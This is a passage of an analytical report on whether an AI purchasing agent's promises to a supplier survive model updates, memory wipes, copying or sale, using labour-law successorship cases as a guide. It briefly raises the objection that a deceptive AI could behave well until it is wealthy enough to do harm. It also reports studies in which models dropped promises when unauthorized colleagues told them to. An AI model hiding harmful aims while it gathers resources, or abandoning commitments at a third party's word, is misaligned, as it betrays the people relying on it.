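An A-corp would act through a secret digital key. An AI system holding the main key could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public register would let the mill check in a fraction of a second that an order came from the A-corp and that the agent placing it was authorized to do so. Anything an AI system did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act. The flour contract would therefore still bind the A-corp after the change of model, because its legal force would depend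 only on the company and the key.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop consistent goals. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so one that holds the main key should share it only with systems it trusts to pursue the same goals. If it chooses badly, the others will waste the A-corp's assets or run up liabilities, and the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to the threat of damages.

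That argument is weakest for an agent that its owner can update at will. A model that predicts its owner will replace it next month has little reason to protect the A-corp's money for the next model, unless the two have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues think competition will favor systems that care about the A-corp itself. That is possible, but A-corps do not exist yet, so it remains a prediction.

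They raise and answer three objections. The first is that they treat software as if it had desires. They reply that an agent only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it feels anything. The second is that a deceptive AI system could behave well until it had enough wealth to do harm. They reply that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas an AI system without an A-corp would gather resources in secret. The third is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps, limit their size and keep them out of critical sectors.

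The second reply depends on courts acting before a harmful A-corp becomes too powerful to control, and the objection is that they might not. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. If DeMott is right that an AI agent is only a tool, its deployers are already responsible for what it does, and there is less need for a new kind of company.

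An A-corp could even leave the mill worse off. Today the mill can claim its €4,800 from the whole bakery chain. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so if the A-corp had bought the flour on its own account and had only €2,000 left, the mill might recover no more than that. If the chain had authorized the A-corp to negotiate on its behalf, ordinary agency law would bind the chain as well. If the owners had given the A-corp too little money or used it to hide a fraud, courts could also hold them liable.

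A-corps would not end disputes about succession either. If the chain sold the A-corp, the flour contract would stay with the A-corp, as a union contract stays with a company in a share sale. But the chain could move the agent's memory, instructions and tools to a new A-corp and leave the contract with the old one. The mill would then be dealing with an agent that still had the whole agreement in its memory but acted for a company that was not a party to it.

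## The labor law tests applied to an updated AI agent

No author appears to have applied labor successorship or the Directive to an AI agent as the party bound by a promise. The closest writing is about workers whom agents replace. For example, Ashurst's *Service contracts, strategic sourcing and the wide reach of AI* discusses whether staff still transfer to a new contractor under TUPE when AI takes over part of their work. The answers below are therefore this report's own reasoning, and no court has tested them.

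This example uses the same bakery chain and mill, but different promises. On 1 March the chain's purchasing agent promises the mill's agent to hold the price at €500 a tonne for 90 days, until 30 May, whatever happens to the market. In return, the mill sets aside 30 tonnes, ten for each month. To show that the price is fair, the mill's agent reveals that a tonne costs €430 to produce, and the chain's agent promises not to tell anyone outside the chain. The chain's agent also owes the mill a €1,000 refund, because in February it deducted the price of two tonnes that it had wrongly recorded as missing. On 31 March the chain's agent changes, with 60 days and 20 tonnes remaining.

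The mill takes the place of the workers in the labor cases because the promises were made to it. The agent before 31 March stands in for the old employer, and the agent afterwards for the new one. *Burns* requires a new employer to negotiate but lets it set its own first terms. *Golden State* requires it to remedy the old employer's wrongs that it knew about, and *Fall River* gives the test for whether the business has continued. Under *Spijkers* and *Süzen*, every obligation passes to the new employer if the business keeps its identity.

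In four of the five changes below, the chain is still the deployer, and ordinary contract law holds it to what its agent agreed to. A sale is the only change after which the labor tests could decide which company is bound. For the other four, the table covers a hypothetical case in which the law, or the rules of an online marketplace, bound the agent itself instead of the company behind it.

| Change on 31 March | Continuity for the mill (*Fall River*) | Price until 30 May (*Burns*) | Secret figure (*Burns*) | €1,000 refund (*Golden State*) | All three (*Spijkers* and *Süzen*) |
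|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, memory kept | Yes | Must negotiate, may change the price | Does not pass | Passes | Probably pass |
| Same model, memory wiped | Doubtful | Must negotiate at most | Does not pass | Passes if knowledge before the wipe counts | Doubtful |
| Two copies, both continuing | Yes, for both | Both must negotiate | Does not pass | Both liable, payable once | Pass, but how to divide them is unclear |
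| Sale to another deployer | Yes, if little else changes | Must negotiate, may change the price | Does not pass | Passes if the buyer knew | Pass, even if the buyer did not know |
| Rival's agent with only the records | Doubtful | Probably nothing | Does not pass | Probably does not pass | Probably do not pass |

### A secret cannot be renegotiated

The result for the secret looks wrong in every row. The Supreme Court released Burns from the old contract so that the parties could bargain again according to their actual strength. That works for a price, because if the new agent offers €440, the mill can refuse and sell its flour elsewhere. But the mill can't take back its production figure. An agent freed from its promise could pass the figure to rival mills, and the mill would have nothing left to trade for the agent's silence.

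*Wiley* is a better guide because the arbitrator there could award benefits that workers had already earned under the old contract, even if they would collect them only later. The mill has likewise done its part by revealing the figure. If the old agent had leaked the figure before 31 March, that would be a past wrong, and *Golden State* would be the closer case.

The refund doesn't fit *Golden State* perfectly either, because that case concerned a breach of a statute and the February deduction was a mistake about money. American buyers of assets usually leave ordinary debts with the seller, so the table is generous to the mill in treating the deduction as a wrong that somebody still has to put right.

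### Which part of an agent is its staff

Under EU law, if the model counts as the agent's staff, like the cleaners in *Süzen*, the chain replaced its whole workforce on 31 March and none of the three obligations passes. If the agent consists mainly of its records, instructions and tools, it is more like the hospital kitchen in *Abler*, and all three pass.

The kitchen is probably a better comparison for a purchasing agent, because much of the agent's value to the chain lies in its record of suppliers, prices and deliveries, which another capable model can use. The chain may also have had no choice about changing models. If the developer withdrew the old model, the chain was in much the same position as the bus operator in *Grafe and Pohle*, which could not have met the new contract's conditions with the old buses.

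British judges have dealt with a similar change of method. A man named Longland classified carcasses by hand until the meat company Anglo Beef took the work back in-house and did it electronically. HRreview reports that the Employment Appeal Tribunal left in place a ruling that his employment had moved to Anglo Beef, because the activity was still classifying carcasses. But Ashurst describes a case in which TUPE did not apply because the nature of the care had changed. The residents of a care home had moved into homes of their own, and staff who used to stay awake on night duty now slept there. On that reasoning, a new model that orders flour from the same mills continues the old agent's work, but one that buys all its flour at auction might not.

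Under the American tests the mill would get less. Little has changed from the mill's standpoint, so the new agent has to negotiate, but it can start by offering the market price. If that price has fallen from €500 to €440, the mill stands to lose €1,200 on the remaining 20 tonnes. But if the chain had first sent a notice saying "Our purchasing agent will go on working with you as usual," it would have to keep paying €500 during the talks. In *First Student*, an employer that promised continuity before it announced new terms had to keep the old ones until the talks ended. Companies send notices like this with many software updates, so the rule could often apply.

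### A memory that disappears

After a wipe, the mill still writes to the same address and gets sensible answers, but the agent replies as if the March agreement had never existed. The mill relied on that agreement more than on the agent's manner of writing, so it could hardly regard its position as "essentially unaltered".

Taken literally, the knowledge rule in *Golden State* would free an agent that no longer has a record of its mistake, so the date on which a court judges knowledge matters. Sugar Law Center's *Successor Liability & the WARN Act* (2025), which covers claims under a federal law on notice of mass layoffs, sets out the test from a 2025 Fifth Circuit decision, *Rose v. Grappler Pressure Pumping*. A court considers whether operations substantially continued, whether the successor had notice of the claims before the acquisition, and whether the predecessor can provide relief.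 If the mill's case depended on what the agent had on record just before the wipe, the deletion would make no difference.

Under the Directive, an obligation passes to the new employer even if nobody disclosed it. But an agent without its records may have lost the identity on which the transfer depends. The result could even depend on where the software stored the promise. In their benchmark, Zhao and Zhao keep an agent's commitments in its identity record, apart from a memory that others can revise, but in the design they used for moving an agent between systems, they let commitments enter the memory. Wiping the memory would therefore destroy a promise stored there but not one kept in the identity record, though what the mill is owed should be the same in both cases.

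A wipe can also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial agents, points out that what a user sees in an account can differ from what the company has deleted on its own systems. The €430 figure could survive in a stored conversation while the note that it is secret disappears, which would be worse for the mill than losing both.

Some promises fail even before a wipe. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. They gave chatbots 293 requests for things like reminders and return calls, and varied the tools available. With no tools and no description of their own limits, four fairly small open-weight models failed in 45.9 percent of responses, for example by promising a reminder they could not send. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent. If the chain clears its agent's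 memory every month and keeps no other record, the agent's 90-day promise was already empty on 1 March. The mill's complaint would then be about the promise, because the wipe was already due to happen.

### Two copies and one promise

Suppose that on 31 March the chain copies the agent, so that one copy buys for its northern bakeries and the other for its southern ones. Both copies have the whole agreement in memory. Labor law has no close equivalent, because a worker cannot be copied. The nearest case is *ISS Facility Services*, which allowed a court to divide a worker's employment contract between two new employers in proportion to the work.

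Each of the three obligations needs different treatment. Both copies can and should keep the secret. Joint liability, as in *Golden State*, suits the €1,000 refund because the mill could collect it from either copy, but only once. The price promise is harder because, if the market rose to €560, each copy might claim the remaining 20 tonnes at €500, and the mill has set aside only 20. Dividing them, say 12 to the north and 8 to the south, would be fair to everybody. It would also leave the mill much better off than a cleaner whose job is split into two part-time ones.

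Division doesn't help if only one agent can take over, as when the old agent promised the mill a single point of contact. Examining the copies more closely may not help either. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, represents an agent's history as a set of states linked by modifications, with a record of which later features descend from which earlier ones. Shkrob calls a criterion structural if it depends only on that record and renaming the parts wouldn't change its answers. If the two copies could trade places without changing the record, a structural criterion must recognize both or neither.

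Shkrob illustrates this with algebra. The polynomial x² + 1 has no real roots, but over the complex numbers it factors into (x − i)(x + i). Swapping i and −i leaves the polynomial unchanged, so nothing in the algebra makes either one "the" square root of −1, and mathematicians simply choose one.

Real copies soon stop being interchangeable, because one runs on the older computer or receives the next message first. A court could use such a detail to choose the successor, but the choice would have nothing to do with the mill's interests. It is better for someone with authority to name the successor before the agent is copied.

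### Selling the agent or switching to a rival

A sale is closest to the labor cases because the deployer changes. Suppose a hotel group buys the chain's purchasing department, including the agent and its memory. Under *Burns*, the group has to negotiate with the mill but does not have to pay the €500. Under the Directive, the group takes on all three obligations, and the chain may no longer be liable. The mill would then be worse off if the hotel group were short of money, unless the law kept both companies liable.

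The agent's memory is much better evidence of knowledge than the Board had in *Golden State*, where it had to infer what a manager told the buyer. But the hotel group may not see that memory until the sale is complete. If the group must have notice before the acquisition, the duty to pay the refund passes to it only if it read the memory before buying, or if a court decides that it should have. The chain can also still pay the refund, which under the Fifth Circuit's test is a reason for keeping the debt with the chain.

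The agent also promised to keep the secret within the chain, so giving its memory to the hotel group would break that promise. But the group can't honor a promise it has no record of. *HGC* (Majid 2026), a proposal for companies that switch between AI providers, treats sharing confidential data with each new recipient as a separate decision, so permission for one provider never extends to the next. Under that rule, the chain would remove the figure before the sale, or ask the mill for permission to share it, and hand over the rest of the memory.

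In the last row of the table, the chain cancels its agent and switches to one from a rival AI company, which gets only the records of orders, payments and agreements. Burns also bought nothing from its predecessor, but it hired most of the old guards, and the rival has taken over nothing comparable. A European court might still find a transfer if it thought the records were the essential part of the business, as the exclusive right to sell Fords was in *Merckx*.

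The British rule for service contracts would lead to the opposite result. The chain is still the client and still needs flour, so the rival's agent would take on all three obligations. This is the better result, since the chain chose to switch and the mill has already set the flour aside. The rule wouldn't help the mill after the sale to the hotel group, because the client would be different.

### What the labor rules do well

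The most useful idea is the distinction in *Burns* between a duty to negotiate and a duty to perform. Holding the hotel group to €500 might cost it €1,200, while talking to the mill would cost it almost nothing, since two agents can exchange offers in seconds. Talks would at least give the mill enough warning to look for another customer. But an agent can also make unacceptable offers indefinitely, and the mill has no Board to decide when the talks have reached a genuine deadlock. A duty to negotiate would therefore need a deadline, perhaps of a few days, with the old price applying until then.

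Holding a buyer liable for debts it knew about also suits software. Before signing, a buyer can search an agent's records for unpaid refunds and, if it finds €1,000 owed, lower its offer by that amount. But under this rule a buyer could avoid liability by not looking. The rule should therefore treat any buyer that had the chance to search the records as knowing what they contained before the sale.

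In *Fall River*, the court took the standpoint of the workers who stayed. For an agent, the equivalent is the standpoint of those who relied on it. The mill can't inspect the chain's model. It sees only a name, an address, orders and payments, and a test based on anything else would make its rights depend on facts it can't learn. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, similarly advises deployers to promise continuity only if they have structures that enforce it. A company that keeps the agent's name and tells suppliers that nothing has changed has little ground to object if a court treats the agent as unchanged.

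However, an impostor with stolen records would look just like the old agent to the mill. So reliance can't show which agent has authority to act, even though it can show who should bear a loss.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Workers are part of the business they have claims against. When Burns hired 27 of Wackenhut's guards, it gained trained staff, and the hiring also showed that the business had continued and gave the union its majority. The mill, by contrast, is an outsider that nobody hires, and its presence is not evidence of whether the agent is the same.

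The nearest substitute is to ask whether the new agent benefits from the earlier agreement. An agent that draws on the flour the mill set aside benefits from the March agreement, and could fairly have to pay the March price. But the refund brings the new agent no benefit, so this reasoning would not bind it to the refund.

The case for imposing obligations without consent is also weaker here. Most workers depend on one job and have no say when their employer sells, whereas a mill dealing with an AI agent has other customers and could have asked for a clause about updates. The mill also can't appeal to industrial peace, which the American cases rely on heavily. A traveler who relied on an airline's AI booking agent would be closer to the worker's position.

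Agents also have no headcount, and the number of parts in one depends on how an engineer divides up the software. A court could count open commitments instead. Suppose the chain's agent has 200 of them, and the hotel group merges them into its own agent, which already has 1,800. The business has moved under the European fraction, because all of the old agent's commitments were transferred, but not under the American one, because they make up only 10 percent of the combined agent's 2,000. The American fraction makes sense where a union has to represent a whole workplace. The mill represents only itself, so its claim should not depend on how many other suppliers the hotel group has.

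The most serious weakness is that a deployer could escape its promises by discarding the agent's memory, as employers escape their obligations by refusing to hire the previous employer's staff. Discarding memory would also be cheaper. An employer has to find and train replacements, but the chain could keep its agent's notes on prices and delivery times, delete the promises and lose nothing. The mill may not be able to rely on the chain's concern for its agent's reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for AI agents, points out that reputation may fail to discipline an agent if a new identity is cheap enough. The agents may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. Arbel and colleagues imagine investigators who arrive three months after an intrusion, when some of the agents involved no longer exist.

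Labor law offers a partial answer, because the Board can treat an employer that unlawfully refuses to hire union members as though it had hired them. A court could similarly treat a deployer that deleted the record of its promises as though it still had that record. The court would then have to examine motives, though, and some deployers will have good reasons for deleting data, such as privacy law. It would be simpler to let the mill prove the promise from its own copy of the messages, because the proof would not depend on the memory of the chain's agent. This would not help a cleaner whom the new contractor turns away, because proving what her old contract said does not give her a place in the new team.

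Finally, tests that weigh many factors take too long to produce an answer. The textile workers' union in Fall River waited more than four years for a final decision. The mill's price promise lasts 90 days, and the mill has to decide on 1 March whether to set flour aside.

A legislature can write a more definite test. The California Labor Code's *Property Service Workers Protection* (2022) makes a new employer liable for wages its predecessor owed if the new employer meets any one of several criteria, such as using substantially the same workforce to offer substantially the same services. Workers can check these criteria without weighing them against each other, but employers can also arrange their business to meet none of them.

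### Naming a successor in advance

Alternatively, the deployer could declare which agent takes over and record who authorized it. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) defines an agent's continuity as an unbroken, authorized line of accepted states. In its design, models and tools can only propose changes. A separate step checks the proposer's authority and whether the proposal still starts from the current state, then installs the new state all at once or not at all. Two rival versions therefore can't both become current. He and Yu checked a simplified model of the protocol across about 2.8 million possible states and found no violation of its rules. This is good evidence for the protocol's logic, but it reveals little about how a company would use it.

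*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) also explains why the record of authority has to be separate from the agent's contents. Suppose two parties present the same memory and each claims to be the successor, but only one has permission. A test that examines only the memory receives identical input from both and must give both the same answer, so it can't accept the rightful successor without sometimes accepting the other.

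In their experiment, a check that compared the text before and after for similarity accepted 60 percent of the invalid changes, and a check of only the line of descent accepted 80 percent. Their full procedure, which also examined authority and evidence, classified all 576 test cases correctly. But they generated the cases themselves and did not test a real change of model.

Majid applies the same idea to purchasing. The company controls a "host" system that keeps the approvals and the record of what the agent sent, and the agent itself can be replaced. Suppose the old agent orders ten tonnes and the connection fails before the mill replies. The chain then switches providers, and the new agent finds no confirmation and places the order again under a new number. The host blocks the second order because the first may have gone through, and releases or cancels it only after checking with the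 mill. Majid has not built the system. It is meant to keep the company in control of its agents, so the mill would benefit only indirectly.

Declared succession is the best way to deal with copies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, observes that an agent can now create lasting copies with no registration and no record of the authority each acts under. But the chain writes the declaration, so it could name no successor, or name one and leave the price promise off the list. A declaration settles who acts for the chain, but the mill still needs a rule about what that agent owes.

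### Asking the new deployer to accept each promise

Express assumption is the *Burns* rule for contracts. The hotel group would be bound only by the promises it agreed to take on, and the mill could read a list of them. But the group would know the market price when it chose. It would accept the €500 price if flour had risen to €560 and refuse it if flour had fallen to €440, so the mill would lose either way.

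The solution is to keep the chain liable until the mill releases it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, defend a rule of this kind for agents that serve a whole team. Only the person owed the promise, or someone authorized by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it, regardless of anyone else's rank. Under this rule, neither a software update nor a sale counts as a release.

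Current models do not follow the rule reliably without help. Wei and colleagues ran six of them through scripted office conversations in which an agent had promised something to one person and a later message cancelled it. Without a stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 percent. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the opposite error, carrying out the promise in 69 percent of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 percent of promises that nobody had cancelled, though some of those requests lacked information it needed.

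GPT-6 Luna handled 49 percent of cases correctly when it had a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel, and 83 percent when it also kept a ledger of its promises. A list of assumed commitments would therefore have a practical use as well as a legal one, because an agent that has just received a new model could work from the list instead of reconstructing its promises from old conversations.

It makes no sense to ask a deployer to assume its promises again when the deployer has not changed. The chain consented on 1 March and chose the update.

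### Letting every promise pass

Under a rule of automatic transfer, the mill would know on 1 March that the price, the secret and the refund would survive any change to the agent. The chain would gain nothing by wiping the memory, and nobody would have to decide which part of an agent counts as its staff. Two problems from the table would remain. Copies would need a way to divide the 20 tonnes, and a sale would expose the secret to the buyer.

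The main objection, which American courts have raised, is that a company may prefer not to buy a failing business if it must take on all its obligations. The objection is weaker for an agent's promises, because most are small and a buyer can search for them. It is serious for promises without an end date, like the link to future pay rises in *Alemo-Herron*. A time limit would deal with most of these, as it does for collective agreements under the Directive.

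Who could impose such a rule depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments, where organizations agree to common rules, from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace for flour could require automatic transfer and refuse access to deployers that ignored it. On the open internet, the mill would have to put the rule in its contract with the chain, and that contract would not bind a later buyer that refused it.

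No single rule suits all five changes. When the deployer stays the same, every promise should carry over, because the deployer made it and chose the change, and a declaration should settle which copy acts. After a sale, anyone who receives the secret figure should have to keep it confidential, and a buyer should owe the refund if it knew of the promise or could have found it. The promised price should bind the hotel group only if the group consents, because it never agreed to that price and may have other plans for its bread. The chain should make up any shortfall. If the group would pay no more than €440 a tonne for the last 20 tonnes, the mill could claim the missing €1,200 from the chain, which had promised €500 a tonne.
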